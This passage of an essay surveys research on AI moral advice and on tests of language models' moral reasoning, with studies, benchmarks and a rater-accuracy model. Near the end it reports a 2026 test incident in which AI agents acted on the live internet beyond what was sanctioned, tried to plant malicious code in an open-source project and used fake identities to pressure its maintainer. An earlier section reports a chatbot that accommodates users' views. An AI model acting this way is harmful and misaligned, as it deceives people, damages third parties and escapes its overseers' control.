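Terwiesch, one of the researchers who compared GPT-4 with Appiah, told Scientific American that someone skilled at persuasion can also convince people that his ethical advice is good. If so, asking people whether advice is good will not show whether it is good or only persuasive.

But style can't easily explain everything. In *A moral Turing test*, Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2026) showed people justifications written by humans and by two models of the GPT-3.5 family. Length, typing errors and the use of "I" influenced whether people thought a computer had written a justification, but were not themselves associated with agreement. In the hardest dilemmas, such as whether to push a man off a footbridge to stop a trolley, people agreed more with the newer model's justifications than with those written by humans.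 They also agreed less with any justification they believed a computer had written. Style may therefore affect agreement partly by influencing who people think the author is. Aharoni and colleagues also note that style and content are hard to separate, because people use an author's words to work out what the author means. For example, a writer who distinguishes "lied" from "kept quiet" makes a moral distinction by choosing words well.

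Agreement with the conclusion may matter more than style. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, had GPT-4o write advice of equal length for both sides of six everyday dilemmas. In one, a man has promised to sell his old laptop to his uncle for $200, then learns he could get $300 online. Participants who read advice to do the generous thing, such as keeping the promise, rated its quality at 79 out of 100 on average, while those who read advice to do the selfish thing rated it at 39. This 40-point gap suggests that people were largely rating the conclusion, though the arguments for selfishness may have been worse.

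A chatbot that adapts its conclusions to its users is therefore likely to get good ratings. Maier, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, gave people a chance to win £97 and asked how much they would donate to a malaria charity if they won. Some first discussed this with ChatGPT-5.5, some with another participant, and some with nobody. People rated the chatbot's advice much more highly than the human advice (d = 0.89, meaning the average person advised by the chatbot gave a higher rating than roughly 81% of those advised by a human). They also found it more trustworthy.

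The human advisers were ordinary participants who wrote about 65 words per conversation, while the chatbot wrote 525, so we can learn little about experts from the comparison. The chatbot also affirmed people's plans in 87% of conversations, compared with 47% for the human advisers. When the researchers asked the model to make the decision itself, it gave the whole £97 to charity 20 times out of 20. When it suggested an amount in conversation, it suggested about £37 on average, almost the same as the human advisers' £36. Suggesting less could sometimes be sensible, since a person who is behind with the rent has a reason to keep the money. But Maier and colleagues attribute the lower figure to the model accommodating the user's perspective, and its users then rated it as more rational and trustworthy than a human being. Donations did not differ significantly between the three groups.

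### When people follow the advice

People can also follow advice without rating it highly. In the first of their three studies, Landes and colleagues told some participants that the advice came from GPT-4o and others that it came from an invented expert, "Frederick Shields, who holds a PhD in philosophy". Participants considered Shields more reliable, but the advice changed their answers by the same amount under either name. Selfish advice also made answers more selfish, even though participants rated it poorly.

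In the second study, 490 people asked a chatbot for help with other problems before consulting it about a moral dilemma. For half of them, the researchers had instructed it to give useless advice on those first problems. When one person asked about lazy teammates, for example, it suggested that daily interpretive dance and three varieties of potted plant might help. These participants rated the chatbot as poor. But when it then gave sensible-looking advice about the dilemma, they changed their answers about as much as people who had received good advice throughout. Direct experience of a bad adviser, which users of moral advice usually lack, made no measurable difference to how much the advice influenced them.

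The third study, with 663 participants, varied the reasons. All of them read a recommendation to take the selfish option. Some also read plausible reasons for it, others a neutral restatement of the dilemma, and the rest absurd reasons, for instance that laptops may become sentient and feel underappreciated if sold too cheaply. The plausible reasons persuaded people no more than the restatement did. With no reasons, people moved about 7 points towards the recommendation on a 100-point scale, and with absurd reasons, they moved about 7 points away from it. (The researchers had not predicted the second result before collecting the data, so it needs repeating.)

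Landes and colleagues conclude that people check whether a piece of advice seems good enough and, if it does, defer to it. This would explain why obvious nonsense puts people off while good reasons don't make the advice more persuasive. That is the most likely explanation, but the good reasons may instead have made no difference because most people could have thought of them on their own. One such reason was that an extra $100 would come in handy, which people might have remembered just by rereading the dilemma. A better test would use a good reason that people tend to miss, such as the risk to Priya, and see whether it persuades them more than a bare recommendation.

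If the researchers are right, people's willingness to follow a chatbot's moral advice is poor evidence that the chatbot is an expert of any kind. Someone who defers to advice because nothing in it seems obviously wrong has not assessed the argument, let alone the conclusion.

### What the raters would have to know

Suppose a model and a columnist give opposite verdicts on a series of cases, so exactly one of them is right each time. Raters choose the correct verdict with probability *r*, and the model is right in a share *a* of the cases. The raters will prefer the model in a share *ar* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *r*) of the cases. If they prefer it 57% of the time and *r* is 80%, the model is right in about 62% of the cases. But if *r* is 40%, the model is right in only 15%.

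Raters could therefore show the same preference whether the adviser is good or terrible. To tell which it is, we would have to know how often the raters themselves are right, which is the checking problem again. With more raters, we could measure their preference more precisely, but not *r*. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made a less technical version of this objection in Scientific American, saying that it would be wrongheaded to assume that crowd workers' quick judgements are more reliable than Appiah's.

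Ethicists would be better than other raters at telling whether the advice contradicts itself, overlooks a standard objection or confuses refusing to lie with volunteering the truth. Their approval would be good evidence of the argument's quality. But they would still have to judge the verdict against their own, as other raters do, and Schuster and Kilov note that medical ethicists disagree about particular cases, general principles and whole ethical frameworks. A mostly utilitarian panel would probably favour a utilitarian chatbot.

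No rater who sees one answer at a time can notice that a model contradicts itself elsewhere. According to Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice*, researchers found that language models tend to answer "no" more often than "yes" to moral dilemmas, even when a change of wording leaves the situation logically the same. Each answer might look wise to the person who receives it. (And even consistently correct answers would show moral performance, which need not amount to competence.)

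Most of the models in these studies, such as GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, are several generations old and much weaker than today's best models. Newer models may well give better advice, and people might prefer it by a wider margin, so the old results should not be used to belittle current systems. But a wider margin would be evidence of better advice only if the raters could recognise a correct verdict.

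### The reputations of human advisers

Raters' approval is still some evidence that a model's advice is good. If experienced hospital consultants had plenty of time to read a hundred recommendations without knowing their source, and found fewer mistakes in the model's than in their colleagues', that would be a good reason to take the model seriously. Consultants know the law and the professional norms, and they would recognise many errors that the public would miss. The public's ratings are also weak evidence in the model's favour if, as Lohmar thinks, ordinary people are right about everyday moral questions more often than not.

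If we dismiss these ratings, we also need to explain how we know that Appiah gives good advice. He is a professor of philosophy and law, so his theoretical expertise is not in doubt. But his reputation for sound verdicts rests on editors, colleagues and readers who find his answers convincing, and they can't check his verdicts either. Approval can't show that he has verdict expertise if it can't show that GPT-4o does. In that case, the comparison shows only that one group of readers liked the model's advice slightly more than a respected columnist's.

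Developers also train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, so a high rating may show only that the training worked. A newspaper that keeps the columnists its readers enjoy also selects for advice people like, though more slowly.

The 900 people who compared GPT-4o's advice with Appiah's were rating advice about other people's problems, and did not have to live with the consequences. A personal reputation can rest on better evidence, since the bus driver's family have at least seen how his advice turned out.

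## What tests of AI moral reasoning measure

Researchers can also test a language model by giving it a moral problem and comparing its answer with an answer key or a list of points that a good answer should include, or by giving it a task and watching what it does. These tests don't depend on whether people like the model's advice. Together, they measure the abilities to analyse a problem, reach a correct verdict, notice which facts matter, and act well. A model might have one of these abilities without the others, as a person might, so we can learn little from a good score until we know which ability it measures.

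### What 69 evaluations tested

In *Beyond Verdicts* (2026), Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers published between 2020 and 2025 that evaluated the moral abilities of language models. Many of the papers tested more than one ability.

| Ability | What the model had to do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching verdicts | Say whether an act is right, or choose between options | 68 |
| Justifying verdicts | Give reasons | 33 |
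| Moral sensitivity | Pick out or weigh the facts that matter | 23 |
| Knowing what is missing | Recognise that it needs more information | 3 |
| Acting | Make choices in an interactive scenario | 2 |

Researchers have mostly treated moral ability as giving the right answer. Only 27 of the papers assessed how good the model's reasoning was, and none investigated whether the reasons a model gave had led to its verdict.

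The figure for moral sensitivity is generous because some of the 23 papers measured it only indirectly, by changing a scenario and seeing whether the model's answer changed. Snoswell and colleagues also found that all but one paper in the survey used scenarios whose writers had already picked out the relevant facts. They compare this to doing 99% of the work for the model and then testing it on the last 1%. For example, a test might tell the model that Tom has padded his taxi claims and that a temp who processed them could take the blame, whereas Nadia had to find both facts in a ledger.

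### Matching an answer key

In 52 of the 69 papers (75%), researchers compared the model's verdicts with reference answers. These answers usually came from people, who might be experts or crowd workers paid a small sum for each judgement.

Kilov and colleagues explain the problem with this by analogy. A system that perfectly predicted people's answers to mathematics questions would repeat their common errors, such as the belief that division always makes a number smaller. It would capture a good deal about people but perhaps no mathematics. Similarly, predicting what most people will say about Tom shows that a model can identify their opinions.

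Suppose that crowd workers are right about 80 out of 100 yes-or-no moral questions, and that researchers use their answers as the key. A model that is right about all 100 will score 80, while a model that copies every one of the crowd's mistakes will score 100. The key therefore ranks the mimic above the better judge. (MedEthEx had the same limit, with a single trainer in place of the crowd.)

An answer key made from majority opinions can also contradict itself, even when each person's opinions are consistent. Snoswell and colleagues take this problem from work on how groups combine their judgements. Suppose three of Nadia's colleagues agree that she must report Tom if two conditions hold: he deceived the firm, and anyone who deceives the firm must be reported. Ann accepts both conditions, so she says to report him. Ben thinks that Tom deceived the firm but that some deceptions needn't be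 reported. Cara thinks that all deceptions must be reported but that Tom deceived nobody, because his manager approved the claims. Each condition has majority support, but Ben and Cara form a majority who say that Nadia needn't report him.

An answer key still works for easy cases, such as whether one may torture a child for fun. Wrong answers to these can reveal terrible judgement, but right answers are not evidence that a model, or a philosopher, has expertise in knowing what is right.

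Snoswell and colleagues would stop looking for an answer key in most other cases and test whether a model is reasonable instead, because they hold that reasonable people can disagree on most moral problems above a certain level of complexity. A reasonable model would keep its verdicts within an acceptable range, justify them adequately, treat similar cases alike and make only understandable mistakes. This seems sensible to want from an adviser in a society whose members disagree, but it is less than verdict expertise. Two consultants could meet all four conditions and give opposite advice about the man with the gangrenous leg, and if there is a correct answer, one of them is wrong.

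### Marking the reasoning

*MoReBench* (Chiu, Lee, Calcott and colleagues, 2025) scores models on their reasoning and does not require a particular verdict. In 58.6% of its 1,000 dilemmas the model advises a person, and in the rest it is an AI system at work and has to decide for itself. For each dilemma, one of 53 people with training or professional experience in moral philosophy wrote a rubric of at least twenty criteria for a good answer, and a second expert reviewed the rubric. The rubrics contain 23,018 criteria in total.

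Each criterion has a weight from +3 for something critically important to −3 for something critically harmful. An answer satisfies a positive criterion by meeting it and a negative one by avoiding it. Its score is, in effect, the weighted share of criteria that it satisfies. For Nadia's problem, an expert might have written four criteria like these:

- It points out that Priya may take the blame (+3).
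- It asks whether Tom's manager approved the claims (+2).
- It mentions how long Nadia and Tom have been friends (+1).
- It advises Nadia to alter the ledger (−3).

An answer that mentions Priya and the friendship, omits the manager and does not recommend altering the ledger scores 3 + 1 + 3 out of a possible 9, or 78%. A blank page would score 33% for not recommending fraud. In the real rubrics, negative criteria carry only about a tenth of the total weight, so a blank page would score roughly 10%.

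About three quarters of the criteria concern identifying considerations or reasoning clearly and logically about them. Most of the others concern whether the answer helps the person find a way forward, and a few concern whether it avoids illegal or harmful advice. The test therefore mainly measures analysis. Chiu and colleagues also checked that it did not favour either verdict. Experts wrote high-quality answers to 30 of the dilemmas, and other experts then wrote equally good answers for the opposite conclusions. The two sets averaged 0.53 and 0.55, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

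This was a success for the design, and it also shows that a score doesn't measure whether an answer is correct. If each of the 30 dilemmas had a correct answer, half of these 60 answers were wrong, and they lost no points for it. A model could likewise score very well on MoReBench and still make the wrong choice every time.

On average, the 14 models tested satisfied 81% of the criteria about avoiding harm but only 48% of those about logical reasoning (here, explaining how competing considerations affect one another). Their scores had almost no relation to their test results in mathematics, coding or general knowledge. At face value, this suggests that being good at formal reasoning doesn't make one good at moral reasoning, although Singer's case for philosophers would lead one to expect that it does.

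But the scores depend partly on how much a model writes down. The main results come from scoring the reasoning a model writes before it answers, and for some commercial models only a summary of that reasoning was available. In several model families, the smallest model scored highest. Chiu and colleagues suggest that larger models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, which would make the scores underrate them. When they corrected the scores for length, the largest model came first in four of the five families they compared.

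A smaller companion test comes closer to measuring theoretical expertise. Experts wrote rubrics for 150 cases in which models had to reason strictly within a given theory. The models scored about 65% on both Kantian and utilitarian reasoning, 58% on Aristotle's virtue ethics and 57% on David Gauthier's contractarianism, which bases morality on agreements that self-interested people would make. Reasoning within a given theory is the skill of Mintz-Woo's Weak Moral Expert, who can work out what each theory implies without knowing which is correct.

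### Giving models the philosophers' task

In June 2026, Zhu and Lazar argued in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that it was unfair to compare the models' answers with the philosophers' lists of considerations, because a good answer selects from the relevant considerations and arranges them. Someone who writes Nadia a page of advice will leave out things she already knows. Zhu and Lazar therefore asked the models to do what the philosophers had done and write rubrics for 100 of the dilemmas. Another language model, the same one that Chiu and colleagues had used as a marker, then judged how much of each human rubric's content appeared in the corresponding model-written rubric.

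| Models | Share of the human rubric captured by the model's rubric | Score for an open-ended answer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.6–89.0% | 68.2–71.9% |
| Four much smaller models | 81.2–86.2% | 53.5–58.4% |

The large models evidently knew most of the considerations they had left out of their answers. Listing nearly everything a philosopher thinks relevant to a dilemma is good evidence of skill in one part of analysis, identifying moral considerations, but much weaker evidence about verdicts. Two people could write identical rubrics and still disagree about what someone should do, because one of them gives Tom's friendship more weight.

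Zhu and Lazar partly grant this. They divide moral reasoning into four parts and think their results support all but the last, which is recommending an action that fits the weighing. Supporting that part would require testing whether the recommendation follows from the argument, and rubrics don't test this. They also say that an answer must be reasonable but need not be correct in every sense. Even the evidence for weighing is limited, because a rubric can show that an answer compares Nadia's friendship with Tom to the risk to Priya, but not that it weighs them correctly.

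The smaller models' results also complicate the optimistic reading. LLaMA 3.2 3B is tiny by current standards, yet its rubrics captured 81.2% of the human content. On average, the large models lead the small ones by about 3 points at writing rubrics and about 15 at answering the question. Either listing considerations is fairly easy, or the marking was too lenient to separate good lists from mediocre ones. Either way, models that could list what matters were not equally able to use it in an answer.

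Zhu and Lazar found that the models' rubrics also contained many points that the philosophers had missed. In the 100 dilemmas they examined most closely, 5,748 points appeared only in a model's rubric and 2,542 only in a human's, a ratio of 2.26 to 1. But much of the models' surplus was advice about how to reason, such as connecting the argument to the conclusion or presenting both sides fairly. If we count only points about consequences, duties and rights, and the obligations of particular roles, the totals are much closer, at 1,448 for the models and 1,330 for the humans, which is still impressive for the models.

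Finally, they argued that many of the human criteria were too specific. The instructions had asked for points that most good answers would include. GPT-5.4 classified 44% of the criteria as failing this requirement and proposed more general versions. With the new wording, the average score of 13 models rose from 70.9 to 89.3. Some of this increase must be a fair correction, because an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion would have failed it. But general criteria are also easier to meet. An answer can meet "considers the effects on other people" without meeting "notices that Priya may take the blame", which is the point that would help Priya. After the rewording, Gemma 3 4B, a small model, scored 89.0, level with much larger ones.

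We also don't know what score a person would get. Zhu and Lazar point out that without people's answers for comparison, a model's score of 60% might be worse than a human's, the same or better. The experts' answers to the 30 dilemmas offer a hint, since even the high-quality ones scored well below the maximum of 1, though each was limited to about 500 words.

### When nobody points out the facts

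Kilov and colleagues ran two experiments that differed mainly in how much help the scenarios gave. They asked six language models and members of the public to identify the relevant features of each scenario, weight them, explain why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. Other members of the public then compared pairs of responses and chose the better one for each task.

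In the first experiment, 590 people judged responses to twelve scenarios from published research. No model did significantly worse than the human respondents on any of the five tasks, and GPT-4o did significantly better on four. These results agree with the studies in which people preferred AI moral advice.

For the second experiment, the researchers wrote twelve new scenarios, removing morally loaded words that might give the answer away and leaving the relevant facts among irrelevant ones. With 586 judges, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's V3 model, three of the six models tested, did significantly worse than the laypeople at identifying the relevant features. Two of them also did significantly worse at weighting those features. None of the six differed significantly from the laypeople at giving reasons or reaching conclusions.

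The reversal that Kilov and colleagues call striking is striking in direction but moderate in size. Their statistical model lets us convert their results into the chance that a judge would prefer one response to another. For identifying relevant features, the chance that a judge would prefer Claude 3.7 Sonnet's response to the human one fell from about 53% in the first experiment, slightly better than even, to about 41% in the second, which is noticeably worse.

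The result suggests that being able to reason about given facts does not bring the ability to notice which facts matter. However, the published scenarios might have been in the models' training data, while the new ones could not have been, so part of the drop could come from the models no longer being able to rely on memory. The two experiments also used different human respondents and judges. A cleaner test would use a single set of new scenarios, highlight the relevant facts in half of the copies and compare the results.

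The second experiment also included professional philosophers chosen for their expertise in moral philosophy. The researchers had predicted that these philosophers would do better than the laypeople. The philosophers had a slight lead at reaching clear conclusions, but they did not do significantly better on any of the five tasks. This is some evidence against the idea that studying ethical theory improves moral sensitivity, and it is consistent with the experiments in which the order of cases swayed ethicists as much as other people.

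The comparison is not strong evidence, because it included only nine philosophers' responses. The researchers also picked the best lay response and the best philosopher's response for each scenario, so they were not comparing typical members of either group. The judges were laypeople, and they might have thought a philosopher's subtle point was irrelevant if they had missed it themselves.

The other limits apply to the models as well. Twelve scenarios about personal relationships cover only a small part of morality, and the judges may have been reacting to style. The models, which included GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash, are several generations old. Lazar, who took part in these experiments, the survey and the reanalysis of MoReBench, has since become more optimistic. In *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* (2026), he writes that current systems are probably better at moral reasoning than the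 median human and apparently now have the perceptual abilities that moral skill requires. He may well be right, and rerunning the second experiment with today's models would be an easy way to check.

### Answering for the right reasons

A model that notices Priya and reaches a sensible verdict may still have used reasoning that will fail next time. Haas and colleagues address this problem in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models* (Nature, 2026), the source of much of the recent discussion of the difference between moral performance and moral competence. UAB Reporter (2026), a publication of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, describes the paper's proposed tests.

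The training data for language models includes most of the familiar moral dilemmas and commentary on them, so Haas and colleagues want tests to use questions that aren't in that data. One of their examples involves artificial insemination and a father who becomes his own half-brother. They also want researchers to ask each question in several wordings and formats. In one case they cite, models gave opposite answers to identical questions depending on whether they had to write a short reply or choose from a list.

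One useful proposal is to change one detail of a scenario at a time, including some details that matter morally and some that don't. For example, it is usually wrong to lie to one's spouse, but not if the lie protects a surprise party. A competent model should change its verdict when the surprise party is added, but not when the lie is moved from Monday to Tuesday.

Tests need both details that should change a model's answer and details that should not. Suppose researchers tell a model that Nadia found the claims on a Tuesday, and then that Tom's manager had approved them in place of overtime. A model that always says "report him," like the employee who follows the handbook, will pass the first test and fail the second. A model that changes its answer at every new detail will do the opposite. Only a model that distinguishes the relevant detail from the irrelevant one can be relied on to pass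 both, and the more such pairs it passes, the harder it is to explain its success by luck or memory.

Like the experiments on the order of trolley cases, these tests can find mistakes without a complete answer key. They also catch a person or model whose verdict fails to change when it should, which those experiments did not. But somebody still has to decide which details matter. That is easy for the day of the week and harder for Tom's friendship with Nadia, since philosophers disagree about whether friendship gives her any reason to keep quiet. So the tests can establish competence where people agree about which details are relevant, but they become less conclusive as cases become more contested.

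Joshua May, a philosopher at the university who co-wrote the paper, objected to researchers who had concluded from people's approval of AI advice that models have moral expertise and can serve as guides. He told UAB Reporter that it is possible to perform well without understanding, and that the language of "moral expertise" "presumes a capacity that we don't have tests for".

May's complaint is fair, and it applies to people too. Nobody has given philosophers or newspaper columnists these tests either, and when researchers tried a simpler test, changing the order of two cases, ethicists did no better than anyone else. The lack of testing also doesn't show that AI systems would fail. May does not believe that current systems have moral competence, but he wants the tests because he thinks future systems might.

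The model's intended use also matters. Someone who asks for a single verdict needs it to be correct, and may not care how the model reached it. A hospital that uses a model to help allocate organs will meet cases that nobody foresaw, and a model that responds to the right considerations is more likely to judge those cases correctly. Haas and colleagues therefore value competence partly as evidence that a model will perform reliably on a large scale.

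### Saying and doing

All these tests grade what a model writes about a moral problem. But developers increasingly let models act as agents that write software, send messages and use other people's systems, where a model's conduct matters more than its opinions. Anthropic's January 2026 constitution for Claude accordingly puts ethical practice ahead of ethical theorising. "Practice" could cover both judging a live situation well and acting on that judgement, and MoReBench tests neither directly.

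Lazar separates analytical competence (recognising and understanding reasons) from behavioural competence (being disposed to act on them). Like Driver, he thinks either can exist without the other. He says his own group has worked mostly on the analytical kind, and that people who want to behave better don't usually regard a doctorate in moral philosophy as the most direct route. He is betting that analytical competence will help with conduct anyway, because no list of rules can cover every situation a capable agent will meet, but he admits he might be wrong.

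An incident in July 2026 showed how badly capable agents can behave. The UK government's AI Security Institute was testing whether AI agents could carry out cyberattacks, with the models' safety filters turned off. Dunton (2026) reports in *AI Security Institute flags 'unsanctioned incident' during cyber testing* that agents tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The models were Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The Institute counted 19 instances of unsanctioned action on the live internet in 122 attempts at two challenges (quoted in Willison, 2026). The attacks failed, and the Institute knew of no harm to anyone.

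Suppose a model tries to insert malicious code into a stranger's project, but when researchers ask it separately about this kind of attack, it answers that attacking would be harmful. A test of its answers could give a very different impression of the model than its behavior would.

An evaluation that tested only verdicts would pass this model on the question where its conduct was worst. The model would be able to label the act harmful, but that ability would not have stopped it from committing the act.

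Such a gap could have several explanations. The model might have recognised the harm during the attack and carried on, like the bus driver who knows he ought to visit his mother. Or it might never have considered the harm, because it was absorbed in a technical task and nobody asked. The researchers would already have picked out the morally important fact in the separate question, as the writers of ready-made scenarios do. If this second explanation were right, the model would have lacked moral sensitivity during the task more than good intentions. It might also have doubted that the target was real. To distinguish these explanations, researchers could interrupt the model during the attack, ask whether it was harming anyone, and see whether it stopped.

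A result from Anthropic is more encouraging for Lazar's bet. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas. This training improved the models' own behaviour, cutting misbehaviour to about zero on one test that put them in fictional dilemmas.

When Kutasov and colleagues used the more obvious method of training a model directly on cases like those in the test, its test score improved, but it did no better on separate audits of its behaviour. It had learned to handle that kind of case, much as the Warsaw students had learned the standard interpretations of the cases their lecturers taught.

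The researchers changed the models' training and then observed their conduct, so their result is better evidence of cause and effect than any comparison between ethicists and other people, since the two groups may have differed before the ethicists studied ethics. It supports the idea that learning to advise well can improve conduct, at least in those models and on that test. It is not evidence for the transfer claim, because that claim is about the accuracy of verdicts and because practice in giving advice differs from studying ethical theory.

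It also does not show that better analysis improved the conduct. Someone who spends a year helping people with their problems may become more considerate without getting better at argument, and the models may have learned the attitudes in the advice along with the reasoning. Researchers could test this by training one model on kind, well-argued advice and another on equally well-argued analyses that set out the considerations but recommend nothing. If both then behaved better, the analysis would account for some of the improvement.
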